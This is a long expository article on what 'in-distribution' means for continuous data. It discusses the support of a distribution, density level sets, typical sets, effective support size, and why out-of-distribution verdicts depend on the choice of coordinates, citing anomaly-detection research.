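# Nominal and effective support: what "in-distribution" means in continuous input spaces

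## What is the support of a distribution, and why does it exclude so little?

In machine learning, an input is in-distribution (ID) for a model if it comes from the same source as the model's training examples, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source. For a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs, another photograph from the same collection is ID and a picture of a fox is OOD. Engineers care about the difference because accuracy on the training source does not guarantee accuracy on other sources.

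The "source" is a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every region of the input space. The input space is the set of all inputs that could in principle reach the model. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, or 3,072 in total, so its input space has 3,072 dimensions. A sample is a finite list of independent draws from the distribution. The training set is a sample, and it is all anyone sees of the distribution.

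Strictly, then, ID and OOD describe where an input came from, and the same photograph could come from two different distributions. In practice, people want to judge an input without knowing its origin, so they need a set of inputs that count as familiar. The lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) define OOD data as any sample outside "the In-Distribution set". Under this definition, foxes, ducks and dog breeds missing from the training set are all OOD for the cat-and-dog classifier. The definition does not specify which set is meant. The standard mathematical candidate is the support of the distribution, but for noisy continuous data the support is often the whole input space.

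### Density, and why it cannot define the support

For continuous quantities, a density $p$ describes the distribution. The probability that a draw $X$ lands between $a$ and $b$ is the area under $p$ between those two values:

$$P(a \le X \le b) = \int_a^b p(x)\,dx$$

The density is a probability per unit of length (or of volume, in more dimensions), so it can exceed 1. For example, a uniform distribution on an interval of length 0.1 has density 10. The area under the density from $a$ to $b$ is zero when $a = b$, so each individual value has probability zero, including the one that is drawn.

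The set where a density is positive does not reliably identify a distribution's support, because the density is not unique. Two functions that differ only on a set of zero length have the same areas under them and describe the same distribution. For example, the usual density of the uniform distribution on [0, 1] is 1 inside the interval and 0 outside. Changing it to 1 at every rational number on the line changes no probabilities, because the rationals together have zero length. But the altered density is positive at points arbitrarily close to every number. Taking the closure of the set where the density is positive (adding all limit points) therefore gives [0, 1] for the usual density and the whole line for the altered one. This method is safe only for a continuous density.

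### The exact definition

The support avoids the problem by looking at regions and never at single points. A point $x$ belongs to the support of $P$ if every open set around it, however small, has positive probability:

$$\operatorname{supp}(P) = \{x : P(U) > 0 \text{ for every open set } U \text{ containing } x\}$$

Call this the nominal support, to keep it apart from the smaller sets that people often have in mind when they use the word.

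Writers often describe the support loosely as the closure of the set of points with positive measure. *Probability, valuations, hyperspace* (2019) gives "the set of points of positive mass" as the intuition, alongside an exact definition. Taken literally, both descriptions make the support of every continuous distribution empty, because no single point has positive mass.

The support of a distribution is the intersection of all closed sets with probability 1, where a closed set is one that contains its own limit points. This agrees with the definition by neighbourhoods. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, Caterini and colleagues, 2022) explains why "the smallest set with probability 1" doesn't work as a definition. Under a Gaussian (the bell curve), the line with any one point removed still has probability 1, but the intersection of all such sets is empty,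 so there is no smallest one.

In ordinary spaces of $D$ real numbers, the support has probability 1. *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2014) gives the argument, which goes back to Cover and Hart. Each point outside the support has some ball around it with probability zero. That ball contains a smaller one that still includes the point and has a rational radius and a centre from a fixed countable set. There are only countably many such smaller balls, each with probability zero, so together they have probability zero, and so does the set of points outside the support.

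### Three examples

The support of the uniform distribution on [0, 1] is the closed interval [0, 1], which has sharp edges. The number 1.001 is outside the support because the interval from 1.0005 to 1.0015 has probability zero. The endpoints are inside because every interval around 0 or 1 has positive probability.

A standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, has the entire real line as its support. An interval of width 0.001 around the number 40 has a probability of about $10^{-351}$. A machine that made a billion draws a second since the Big Bang would have made fewer than $10^{27}$ by now, so nobody will ever see a draw from that interval. But its probability is still positive, as it is for any interval around any number, so 40 belongs to the support just as 0 does.

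The third, stranger example is a distribution over the rational numbers. We list them in some order and give the first one probability 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on, which leaves the irrationals with probability zero. Every interval still has positive probability because it contains a rational number, so the support is again the whole line, including numbers such as $\sqrt{2}$ that are never drawn.

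The distribution on the rationals and the Gaussian have the same support, yet a single draw, read with infinite precision, would be enough to tell which of them produced it, because a Gaussian draw is irrational with probability 1. *Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows* (2019) proves that if every event with probability zero under $Q$ also has probability zero under $P$, then the support of $P$ lies inside that of $Q$. The converse is false, as these two distributions show.

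It also takes very little to give a distribution full support. In one of its proofs, *On differentiability and mass distributions of typical bivariate copulas* (2024) takes any distribution on an interval and mixes in a share $1/n$ of another whose support is the whole interval. The mixture has full support for every $n$ and converges to the original as $n$ grows. The same method works on the line or in 3,072 dimensions, where replacing one draw in a trillion with a Gaussian draw extends the support to the whole space.

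### Thin data and added noise

The usual reason to hope that real data are better behaved than this is the manifold hypothesis, which holds that high-dimensional data lie on a smooth surface of far fewer dimensions, as the two-dimensional surface of a globe sits in three-dimensional space. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) collects the arguments for it. Filling in pixels at random would in effect never produce a natural image, so natural images are sparse. Any natural image can also be deformed slightly to give another, so natural images are smoothly connected. The sample needed to estimate a general density grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, yet generative models (models that learn to produce new data) succeed on images. Studies that estimate the dimension of image datasets from distances between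 neighbouring images find values orders of magnitude below the number of pixels.

If the hypothesis held exactly, the support would be just what one wants. The surface has zero volume, so nearly every conceivable input would lie outside it. (The data would then have no density in the ordinary sense, since integrating any function over a set of zero volume gives zero.)

Brown and colleagues argue for a refined version, in which images lie on several separate surfaces of different dimensions, roughly one per class. They compared one generative network for a whole dataset with one network per class, using the same amount of computation. Splitting by class improved FID, a measure of image quality where lower is better, from 19.1 to 13.5 on MNIST (handwritten digits) and from 146.7 to 133.3 on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Splitting at random made both scores worse. On CIFAR-100, which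 has fewer images per class, splitting by class worsened the score from 145.0 to 209.9. They conclude that the support is disconnected, and *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) still cites the work as evidence for separate surfaces.

This seems too strong as a claim about the nominal support. A bridge of very low probability between the 2s and the 8s would connect the support but probably not change the scores. *Normalizing flow sampling with Langevin dynamics in the latent space* (2023) notes that, when training on finite samples, areas of low probability are likely to be mistaken for areas of zero probability. The experiment is good evidence about where most of the probability lies, which is not the same as the nominal support.

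And the thin surface does not survive noise. Suppose the clean data $Y$ lie on a surface $M$, and a sensor adds independent noise with density $p_\varepsilon$. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) proves that the noisy data have an ordinary density, namely

$$p(x) = \int_M p_\varepsilon(x - y)\,dP_Y(y)$$

The density at $x$ is the average, over clean data points $y$, of the density of the noise that would carry $y$ to $x$. If the noise is Gaussian in every direction, its density is positive for every pair $x$ and $y$. The average is therefore positive everywhere, and the support is the whole space. This holds for any nonzero amount of noise.

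Song and Ermon (2019) used this in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*. They needed the gradient of the log-density, which does not exist for data on a thin surface. When they trained a network to estimate it on the original CIFAR-10 images, the training loss fell at first and then fluctuated irregularly. The loss converged after they added Gaussian noise with variance 0.0001 to pixel values between 0 and 1. This noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, or about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps, and is almost invisible to the eye, but it extends the support to all of $\mathbb{R}^{3072}$, including pictures of pure static. Even an image that differs from a clean one by 0.4 in every brightness value is in the support, although the noise density there is about $10^{-1{,}067{,}000}$ times its peak value.

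The result depends on the Gaussian's unbounded tails. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (2018) analyses data near a surface with bounded noise, which only thickens the surface or adds a bounded region around it. Whether the support is the whole space or a bounded region therefore depends on how the noise behaves at magnitudes nobody has measured, so for most purposes it is a modelling choice.

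### Digital images

A stored photograph is discrete. Images in CIFAR-10 consist of whole numbers from 0 to 255, as *Compression with Flows via Local Bits-Back Coding* (2019) notes, so each one is a point on a finite grid. Because grid points are isolated from one another, each forms a neighbourhood by itself, and the loose description of the support as the set of images with positive probability is exactly correct here. The support need not include all $256^{3072}$ (about $10^{7398}$) possible 32 by 32 colour images.

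What is missing is any way to find out which of them belong. A sample settles the matter for the images it contains, 50,000 of them in CIFAR-10's training set. For all the others, a probability of $10^{-100}$ and a probability of zero lead to the same observations. If sensor noise has even a minute chance of moving any pixel to any value, all $10^{7398}$ images are in the support. If it has not, some are missing. Both hypotheses predict the same photographs. (Language models face a relative of this problem, since the softmax function at their output gives every possible next token a positive probability.)

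Developers often make the data continuous again before they fit a model. *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) describes the standard step of adding uniform noise between −0.5 and 0.5 to every value. Each possible image then becomes a small cube, and the support becomes a union of cubes. Adding Gaussian noise to the same photographs would make the support the whole space.

### What the support does settle

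A point outside the support has a neighbourhood with probability zero, so with probability 1 no sample of any size contains a point from that neighbourhood. Where such points exist, we can call them foreign with as much certainty as is possible for any input, and without choosing a threshold. For example, a camera that records brightness values from 0 to 255 cannot produce a value of −40.

Any continuous map $f$ with a continuous inverse, such as a change of units or a smooth warping of the axes, also preserves membership in the support. It turns the neighbourhoods of $x$ into neighbourhoods of $f(x)$ with the same probabilities, so $x$ is in the old support exactly when $f(x)$ is in the new one. The number of separate pieces therefore stays the same too. This limits normalizing flows, which are generative models that use such a map to warp a Gaussian into the shape of the data. A Gaussian's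 support is in one piece, so no such map can produce a support in two pieces, and as a flow gets closer to doing so, the amount it must stretch the space in between grows without limit.

The nominal support is robust, but it is rarely what researchers mean by "support". Valdenegro-Toro writes that a density model fitted to the training set would give zero density to points outside that set, but kernel density estimation with Gaussian kernels, a common way to fit such a model, gives positive density everywhere. *Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling* (2026) starts from regions of zero training density but then takes the support to be the range that a finite set of points covers. Song and Ermon describe "approximately disjoint supports" that may be the same support, joined by regions of small density. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Variance-Invariance-Covariance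 Regularization* (2023) uses an "effective support", the points where the density exceeds some threshold $\epsilon$. One could equally use a region that holds 95% of the probability. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) lists a practical definition of support for neural network training as an open problem, because training never samples most of the data within the support. All of these point to some set smaller than the nominal support, but not to the same one, which leaves open which set people mean by "in-distribution".

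## How can the region that holds nearly all the probability be defined?

A probability level alone does not define a region, so a further rule is needed to choose among the sets that reach that level. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that infinitely many sets hold 95% of a distribution. For a standard Gaussian, these include the interval from −1.96 to 1.96, all values below 1.645, and the whole line except the stretch from −0.063 to 0.063. The last set keeps both tails but leaves out the values where the density is highest.

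### The smallest set

The most common rule keeps the points where the density is highest. A density level set contains every point whose density exceeds a threshold $\lambda$, and one lowers $\lambda$ until the set holds the required probability:

$$L_\lambda = \{x : p(x) > \lambda\}, \qquad P(L_\lambda) = 0.95$$

For the standard Gaussian, a threshold of about 0.058 gives the interval from −1.96 to 1.96.

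Scott and Nowak (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*, start from size instead. Given a probability level $\alpha$ and a reference measure $\mu$, which is the notion of volume in use, the minimum-volume set is the smallest one that holds at least $\alpha$:

$$G^*_\alpha = \arg\min_G \{\mu(G) : P(G) \ge \alpha\}$$

Both rules lead to the same set. To see why, suppose another set $G$ also holds at least 95% of the probability. It must include at least as much probability from outside $L_\lambda$ as it leaves out from inside. In the part left out, the density is above $\lambda$, so each unit of probability takes up less than $1/\lambda$ of volume. Outside $L_\lambda$ the density is at most $\lambda$, so each unit takes up at least $1/\lambda$. Therefore $G$ cannot have a smaller volume than $L_\lambda$.

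The converse, that every minimum-volume set is a level set, holds only under a condition, which *Level sets and minimum volume sets of probability density functions* (Nuñez Garcia, Kutalik and colleagues, 2003) works out. The converse fails where the density is flat. Under the uniform distribution on [0, 1], for example, any subset of length 0.95 is a smallest set holding 95% of the probability, even if it has many gaps. But no level set holds exactly 95%, because every threshold includes either the whole interval or none of it. If the density is bounded and has no flat parts, the minimum-volume set is unique apart from differences of zero volume, as *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking* (2017) explains.

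A level set can consist of several separate pieces even when the nominal support is connected. For example, an equal mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviation 1, centred at −5 and 5, has the whole line as its support. Its 95% level set consists of two intervals, each extending about 1.96 either side of a centre, and excludes 0. Brown and colleagues present evidence that image data lie in separate pieces. That claim is much safer when made about level sets than about the nominal support, because the pieces could be joined by regions of very low probability, which level sets leave out.

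Scott and Nowak recommend fixing the probability level and not the density threshold, partly because the threshold depends on the units. If one rescales the pixel values of a 32 by 32 colour image from the range 0 to 1 to the range 0 to 255, every density falls by a factor of $255^{3072}$, or about $10^{7393}$. A fixed threshold would then pick out a completely different set of images, while the smallest 95% set would contain the same images as before. (Uneven stretching of the coordinates does change it.)

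In low dimensions the set is easy to estimate. One procedure that Scott and Nowak test divides the space into equal cells, sorts them by how many training points they contain, and adds cells, fullest first, until they hold the required share.

The smallest set would also be the best detector if foreign inputs were spread evenly over some large region containing it. The share of them it accepted would then be proportional to its volume, so no other set that accepts 95% of familiar inputs would accept fewer foreign ones. Real foreign inputs are rarely spread evenly, so this is a reason to use the smallest set by default, but it doesn't guarantee that the set will work.

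### The typical set

In many dimensions, draws almost never land near the point of highest density, although in one dimension they land there most often. For example, if a point has 1,000 coordinates, each drawn independently from a standard Gaussian, the density is highest at the origin. The point's squared distance from the origin, $r^2$, is a sum of 1,000 squares, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has mean 1,000 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2000} \approx 44.7$. The distance $r$ is therefore close to $\sqrt{1000} \approx 31.6$, with a spread of about $44.7/(2 \times 31.6) \approx 0.7$, so nearly all draws lie in a thin shell around that radius.

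The log-density depends only on this distance:

$$\log p(x) = -500 \log(2\pi) - \frac{r^2}{2}$$

The last term is zero at the origin and about −500 at a typical draw, so the density is about $e^{500}$, or $10^{217}$, times higher at the origin. Yet a draw lands within distance 1 of the origin with a probability of only about $10^{-1285}$, because there is hardly any volume near the centre. In 1,000 dimensions, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by $2^{1000}$.

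Discrete data behave the same way. *Typical Sets and the Curse of Dimensionality* (Carpenter, 2017) considers 100 independent trials, each with an 80% chance of success. The most probable sequence is 100 successes, with a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-10}$. Each sequence with 80 successes is about a trillion times less probable, but there are more than $10^{20}$ of them. The number of successes falls between 69 and 90 99% of the time.

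The typical set captures where draws land. It contains the points whose log-density is close to the average log-density of a draw. If $H$ is the entropy, meaning the average of $-\log p(X)$, the condition is

$$\left| -\log p(x) - H \right| \le \varepsilon$$

Information theorists state this definition for long sequences of draws and average the log-density over the sequence. Machine learning researchers often apply it to a single high-dimensional point, as here. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) derive a simpler form for a standard Gaussian in $D$ dimensions, $|r^2 - D| \le 2\varepsilon$, which is a shell around radius $\sqrt{D}$.

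With $D = 1000$, the shell holds 95% of the probability when $\varepsilon$ is about 44, and it runs from radius 30.2 to radius 33.0. The origin is well outside the shell because its log-density is 500 above the average, far more than $\varepsilon$. The 95% density level set is a solid ball of radius 32.8 centred at the origin. Its overlap with the shell holds about 93% of the probability, but only the ball contains the origin and the points near it.

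The smallest set includes the interior, where very few samples land, because the interior adds almost no volume. The part of the ball within radius 30.2 makes up about $10^{-36}$ of its volume and holds about 2% of the probability. A set that leaves out that 2% has to extend further out, where a small increase in radius adds much more volume, and the shell has about 400 times the volume of the ball. Nalisnick and colleagues note that the typical set is not the smallest high-probability set but is of the same order of size. A factor of 400 fits that description here because it comes to only 0.6% per dimension.

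Whether the origin should count as familiar depends on the purpose. Nalisnick and colleagues give the example of a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image. The grey image has the highest density, but samples from the distribution never resemble it. The shell is the better definition for judging whether an input could plausibly be a draw. But the origin is about 31.6 from each draw, while two draws are usually about 44.7 apart, so the origin is closer to the training examples than a fresh draw is. Someone who cares about nearby examples might reasonably prefer the ball.

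The typical set and the level set differ less in low dimensions. In one dimension, the 95% typical set is the interval from −1.96 to 1.96, the same as the level set, because a band of log-densities wide enough to hold 95% of the probability also includes the peak. At 50% the two still differ, since the level set runs from −0.67 to 0.67 while the typical set is a pair of intervals covering distances of about 0.42 to 1.35 from zero. *The typical set and its relevance to Bayesian computation* (Gelman, 2020) works through the case of 10 dimensions. There the log-density at the peak is 5 above average, and a band of 5 either side of the average holds only 97% of draws, so the 99% typical set includes the peak, which it does not in 100 dimensions. Gelman suggests that it is often clearer to discuss the log-density itself and its distance from its average.

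The typical set is most useful for computing averages. Carpenter explains that, for well-behaved functions, the average over the typical set is close to the average over the whole distribution. A sampling algorithm can therefore ignore the density's peak.

### Effective support size

For discrete data such as species or words, one can count elements instead of measuring volume, but the number of elements with positive probability is as fragile as the nominal support. *On the Complexity of Estimating the Effective Support Size* (Goldreich, 2019) uses a more robust count, the $\varepsilon$-effective support size of $P$. This is the smallest number $k$ such that some distribution on $k$ elements is within $\varepsilon$ of $P$ in total variation distance. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Goldreich shows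 that discarding the least probable elements, up to a total probability of $\varepsilon$, leaves this many elements. They form a minimum-volume set at level $1 - \varepsilon$, with volume measured by counting.

The count can depend heavily on $\varepsilon$. Suppose 950 elements have a probability of 0.001 each, and the remaining 5% is spread evenly over 50 billion others. The effective support size is 900 at the 90% level and 950 at 95%, but more than 10 billion at 96%. Goldreich uses distributions of this shape to prove that no algorithm can efficiently approximate the size at one exact $\varepsilon$. The problem becomes workable if the answer only has to be right for some $\varepsilon$ within a range. For that version, *Estimating the Effective Support Size in Constant Query Complexity* (Narayanan and Tětek, 2022) gives an algorithm whose number of queries does not grow with the size of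 the support, provided it can look up the exact probability of each element it draws.

Those probabilities are usually unknown. *Testing Support Size More Efficiently Than Learning Histograms* (Ferreira Pinto and Harms, 2026) works from samples alone and describes a collector who has 10,000 jars and wants a specimen of every fish species in a lake. No sample can rule out more, extremely rare species. But the collector can distinguish a lake with at most 10,000 species from one where every set of 10,000 species leaves out at least 0.1% of the fish. This takes fewer fish than estimating the whole list of species frequencies.

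*Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) replaces $\varepsilon$ with a sample size $n$ and defines the effective support size as the number of distinct classes that typically appear in $n$ draws. The sample size therefore determines how rare a class can be and still count, and the effective support grows with $n$.

A smoother measure of size needs neither a threshold nor a sample size. Grendár (2006), in *Effective Support Size*, begins with two distributions over two outcomes, one with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 and the other with 0.999 and 0.001. Both have a support of size 2, though the second hardly varies. Grendár asks for a measure that is continuous and treats all outcomes alike, that lies between 1 and the number of possible outcomes, that ignores impossible outcomes, and that multiplies when one combines independent variables. A whole family of measures meets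 these requirements:

$$S_\alpha(P) = \Big(\sum_i p_i^\alpha\Big)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a positive parameter, not a probability level. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the formula becomes $\exp(H)$, the exponential of the entropy. At $\alpha = 2$ it is one divided by the probability that two draws coincide, and for very large $\alpha$ it approaches one divided by the largest probability. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the three values are 1.38, 1.22 and 1.11.

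Grendár favours $\exp(H)$, mainly because it gives more sensible values for continuous distributions. For a standard Gaussian it is 4.13, compared with 2.51 for very large $\alpha$. This preference is more a matter of taste than of proof, and Grendár leaves open whether other reasonable requirements would favour another member of the family. The probability held by an interval of length $\exp(H)$ depends on the distribution. For the standard Gaussian, a central interval of length 4.13 holds 96%, and the 95% interval has length 3.92. For the uniform distribution on [0, 1], $\exp(H)$ is 1, the length of the entire support.

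The larger limitation is that $\exp(H)$ is a number, not a set, so it can't be used to decide whether a given input belongs to the region. It is useful for comparing how varied datasets are. *Counterfactual reasoning* (Miller, Schölkopf and Guo, 2025) uses it to measure the variety of the synthetic regression problems used to train transformers. Transformers trained on more varied problems had lower error, both on problems from the training distribution and on problems from a different one.

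### Choosing the probability level

Nuñez Garcia and colleagues interpret $1 - \alpha$ as the share of genuine inputs that the set wrongly leaves out. At the 95% level, a system that receives a million familiar photographs a day flags 50,000 of them. That could be acceptable if a flag only triggers a second automatic check, but not if it calls a doctor. The right level depends on how serious a false alarm is, how often foreign inputs arrive and how much harm they do, none of which is a property of the training distribution.

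Nuñez Garcia and colleagues propose plotting the region's volume against the probability it contains, to show how quickly the region grows. For a one-dimensional standard Gaussian, the region is an interval whose length is 3.29 at 90%, 3.92 at 95%, 5.15 at 99% and 6.58 at 99.9%, and it increases without limit as the level approaches 100%. The curve has no natural cutoff. In 1,000 dimensions, going from 95% to 99.9% increases the ball's radius only from 32.8 to 33.8, but it multiplies the volume by more than $10^{13}$.

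Some distributions do have a break, such as the one with 950 common elements and 50 billion rare ones. Even then, the probabilities do not show whether the rare elements are recording errors or real cases. In *Optimal level sets for representing a bivariate density function*, Delicado and Vieu say that levels for plots are commonly chosen arbitrarily, most often 25%, 50% and 75%. The 95% level used in detection work seems to be a similar convention.

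### What happens to rare but legitimate inputs

A 95% set can leave out a much larger share of one group than of another. Suppose a medical measurement follows a standard Gaussian in 99% of patients, while the other 1% have a condition that shifts the mean to 10 with the same spread. The density among the rare patients peaks at 0.004, well below the threshold of about 0.048 for the 95% level set, so the set leaves out practically all of them but only 4% of the other patients. Raising the level does not help until it reaches about 98.8%. The set still contains exactly 95% of the data overall, so checking its total coverage would not reveal the problem.

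Density depends on both the size of a subgroup and how tightly its members cluster. If the rare patients' measurements had a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 1, the 95% set would include about 60% of them.

In high dimensions, whether these sets include a subgroup depends far more on the subgroup's spread than on its share of the data. If 1% of the data in the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian example is moved to a distant centre without changing its shape, its rarity lowers the log-density of those points by about 4.6. This is small compared with the ordinary spread of 22 in log-density among draws, and the 95% level set still includes about 93% of the subgroup. If the subgroup's standard deviation is also 10% larger in every coordinate, its log-density falls by a further 95 or so, and the level set excludes more than 99% of it. The typical set excludes more than 99% of this wider subgroup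 too, but it also excludes more than 99% of a subgroup whose standard deviation is 10% smaller, because the log-density of those points is too high. It might exclude photographs of a rare subject against a plain background for the same reason.

The definition of effective support size excludes the rarest elements first. The collector with 10,000 jars could cover 99.9% of the fish and still lack every rare species, which is a poor result if the goal is to collect one of each.

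If the subgroup is known and labelled, one can fit a separate 95% set to it and accept any input that falls in either set. If nobody has noticed the subgroup, the main remedy is to raise the overall level, which also means accepting more foreign inputs.

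## Why does that region change with the coordinates?

The smallest set that holds 95% of the probability depends on the coordinates, because they determine how size is measured. Suppose a laboratory measures a concentration whose natural logarithm follows a standard Gaussian (a lognormal variable). On the raw scale, the shortest interval that holds 95% of the probability runs from 0.026 to 5.19. On the log scale it runs from −1.96 to 1.96, which corresponds to concentrations from 0.14 to 7.10. So although the distribution, the rule and the probability level are the same in both cases, a concentration of 6 is out-of-distribution on the raw scale and in-distribution on the log scale. The reverse is true of a concentration of 0.1.

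The nominal support doesn't have this problem, because a continuous map with a continuous inverse preserves membership in it.

### The change-of-variables formula

Let $f$ be a smooth, invertible map that gives each point $x$ a new coordinate $z = f(x)$. In one dimension, $f$ turns a very short interval of width $dx$ around $x$ into one of width $|f'(x)|\,dx$. The interval holds the same probability as before, so the density falls by a factor of $|f'(x)|$. In several dimensions the formula is

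$$p_Z(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|\det J_f(x)|}$$

The Jacobian $J_f(x)$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of $f$ at $x$. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which $f$ multiplies the volume of a tiny region around $x$. The density goes down where $f$ spreads points apart and up where $f$ pushes them together.

For the logarithm, $f'(x) = 1/x$, so the density on the log scale is $x$ times the density on the raw scale. The raw density is 21 times higher at 0.1 than at 6. But 6 is 60 times 0.1, so after multiplying by $x$, the density is 2.8 times higher at 6 than at 0.1. The peak also moves, from a concentration of 0.37 on the raw scale to a concentration of 1 on the log scale.

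A linear map multiplies all volumes by the same factor, even if it stretches one axis more than another. It therefore keeps points in the same order of density, and the smallest 95% set contains the same inputs as before. Only a map whose stretching varies from place to place can change the set.

A density is the probability of a tiny region divided by the region's size under some reference measure. As Le Lan and Dinh point out, new coordinates change only the size. One could get the log-scale interval without transforming the variable, by measuring the size of an interval from $a$ to $b$ as $\log b - \log a$ instead of $b - a$.

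Discrete data also need a reference measure, because someone has to decide what counts as one element. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives the example of a dataset with 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If half the animals are dogs and all breeds within a species are equally common, each dog breed is one hundredth as probable as each cat breed. A model that assigns probabilities to breeds then scores every dog as far more foreign than any cat, while a model that assigns them to species scores dogs and cats equally.

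### How far a change of coordinates can go

Le Lan and Dinh start from the principle that, given unlimited data and a perfect model, whether an input counts as anomalous should stay the same under any continuous, invertible change of coordinates. They reason that being anomalous is a property of the object, and the input is only one of many possible descriptions of that object. Classification already works this way, because a perfect classifier for one description also works for any other if each input is translated back first.

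Density-based methods violate this principle because a change of coordinates can make the density uniform. In one dimension, replacing each value by its percentile gives a uniform distribution on [0, 1]. In more dimensions, the map replaces the first coordinate by its percentile, the second by its percentile among points with the same first coordinate, and so on. The Jacobian determinant of this map at $x$ is $p(x)$, so the new density is $p(x)/p(x) = 1$ everywhere. This works for any strictly positive density on a convex support (one that contains the line segment between any two of its points). In the new coordinates, no density threshold can separate one input from another.

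Another map gives the points almost any densities one likes. Choose a continuous function $s(x)$ that stays above some positive number. Keep every coordinate except the last, and replace the last by

$$z_D = \int_0^{x_D} \frac{p(x_1, \dots, x_{D-1}, t)}{s(x_1, \dots, x_{D-1}, t)}\,dt$$

This stretches space by a factor of $p(x)/s(x)$ at $x$, so the new density there is $s(x)$. For example, $p$ could be a standard Gaussian in one dimension, and $s$ could be 0.1 between −0.063 and 0.063 and 1 everywhere else. A smooth approximation to this $s$ also works. The middle interval holds 5% of the probability and now has the lowest density, so the 95% level set is the whole line except that interval around the original peak.

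The typicality test fails for the same reason. A change of coordinates adds $\log|\det J_f(x)|$ to $-\log p(x)$ and the average of that quantity to the entropy $H$:

$$-\log p_Z(f(x)) - H_Z = \big[-\log p_X(x) - H_X\big] + \log|\det J_f(x)| - \mathbb{E}\big[\log|\det J_f(X)|\big]$$

The last two terms cancel if the stretching is the same everywhere, so a change of units doesn't affect which points are in the typical set. Otherwise, these terms can move a point into or out of the set. In the example with $s$, the entropy is 0.115, while $-\log p$ is 0 for most points and 2.30 in the middle stretch, so the test rejects the middle. After the map to a uniform distribution, $-\log p$ equals the entropy at every point, so the test accepts them all.

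Many generative models map their data to a standard Gaussian, but Le Lan and Dinh prove that requiring this standard form does not avoid the problem in two or more dimensions. They first transform the Gaussian into a uniform distribution. Then they rotate a small region around the midpoint of two chosen points, by half a turn at the points' distance from the midpoint and by less towards the edge. The rotation preserves volume, so the distribution stays uniform, and reversing the first step restores the original Gaussian. The two points have now swapped places, so an input that was at the peak can be far out in the tail.

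Even with the coordinates fixed, whether a point is typical depends on which quantity one measures. In the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, the origin is atypical in its distance from the centre. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* notes that one could equally measure the average of the coordinates, which is close to 0 for nearly all draws. The origin is typical by that measure. A point whose coordinates all equal 1 is at a typical distance from the centre, but its average is more than 30 standard deviations above 0.

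### An example from particle physics

Coordinates like these have to be chosen deliberately, so we also need to know how much difference an ordinary choice makes. Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, tested one such choice on simulated collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. They described each collision by the masses of its two main jets, which are narrow sprays of particles. These masses span a wide range, so physicists often take their logarithms first.

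The researchers trained a normalizing flow to estimate the density of ordinary collisions, once from the masses and once from their logarithms. Each time they selected the 1% of events with the lowest density. The two selections had only about 20% of events in common.

Some of this disagreement could come from errors in the estimated densities, but the formula implies a disagreement even with perfect estimates. The density on the log scale is the original density times the product of the two masses, so taking logarithms makes heavy jets look more familiar and light jets less familiar.

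### Should the verdict depend on the coordinates?

Reviewers for the conference ICLR rejected Le Lan and Dinh's paper mainly because they disagreed with its principle, according to appliedAI TransferLab, a German machine learning group. The group sides with the reviewers in its own review of the paper. On this view, the verdict can legitimately depend on the representation, because the representation carries knowledge about which inputs resemble each other.

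The group supports this with a thought experiment. Scientists know that the state of a newly discovered particle is uniformly distributed on [0, 1], except in one short interval where the density is half as high, and they want to find that interval. Their only instrument compares two particles and shows which has the higher state, so for each particle they record the percentage of others that rank below it. These percentiles are uniformly distributed wherever the interval is, so no amount of data will locate it. A method that had to give the same result in all coordinates would do no better with direct measurements of the states.

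In one dimension, such a method can only pick out percentiles that it fixed in advance, so it is useless for finding gaps. For example, 0 is at the 50th percentile of both a standard Gaussian and an equal mixture of narrow Gaussians at −5 and 5. The Gaussian is densest at 0, while almost none of the mixture's data lie near it, but the method must accept 0 in both cases or reject it in both.

The problem is worse in two or more dimensions. For any two interior points, Le Lan and Dinh's rotation gives a map that swaps them but leaves the distribution unchanged. A method that depends only on the distribution must give the same results before and after the swap, so if it also satisfies the principle, it must treat the two points alike. This holds for every pair, so the method must accept all interior points or reject all of them.

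The principle is therefore too strong for any method that learns from familiar data alone. But this doesn't justify the coordinates people use. Le Lan and Dinh point out that pixel values come from cameras, film and processing steps that engineers tuned for other purposes. Coordinates carry useful knowledge about foreign inputs only if someone chose them with those inputs in mind, or happened to choose well. Le Lan and Dinh also recommend making prior knowledge explicit, so the two sides are closer than the rejection of the principle suggests.

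### What a choice of coordinates assumes

A result from the theory of statistical tests shows what kind of knowledge the coordinates supply. Suppose familiar inputs have density $p$ and foreign inputs have a known density $q$. A test flags every input in some region $R$, and its false-alarm rate is $P(R)$. The Neyman–Pearson lemma states that, at a given false-alarm rate, the test that catches the most foreign inputs is the one that flags points where the density ratio is high:

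$$R = \left\{x : \frac{q(x)}{p(x)} > t\right\}$$

The proof is the same exchange argument that shows that a level set is the smallest set, with the probability of foreign inputs in place of volume. Any other region with the same false-alarm rate leaves out points where the ratio is above $t$ and instead includes points where it is at most $t$.

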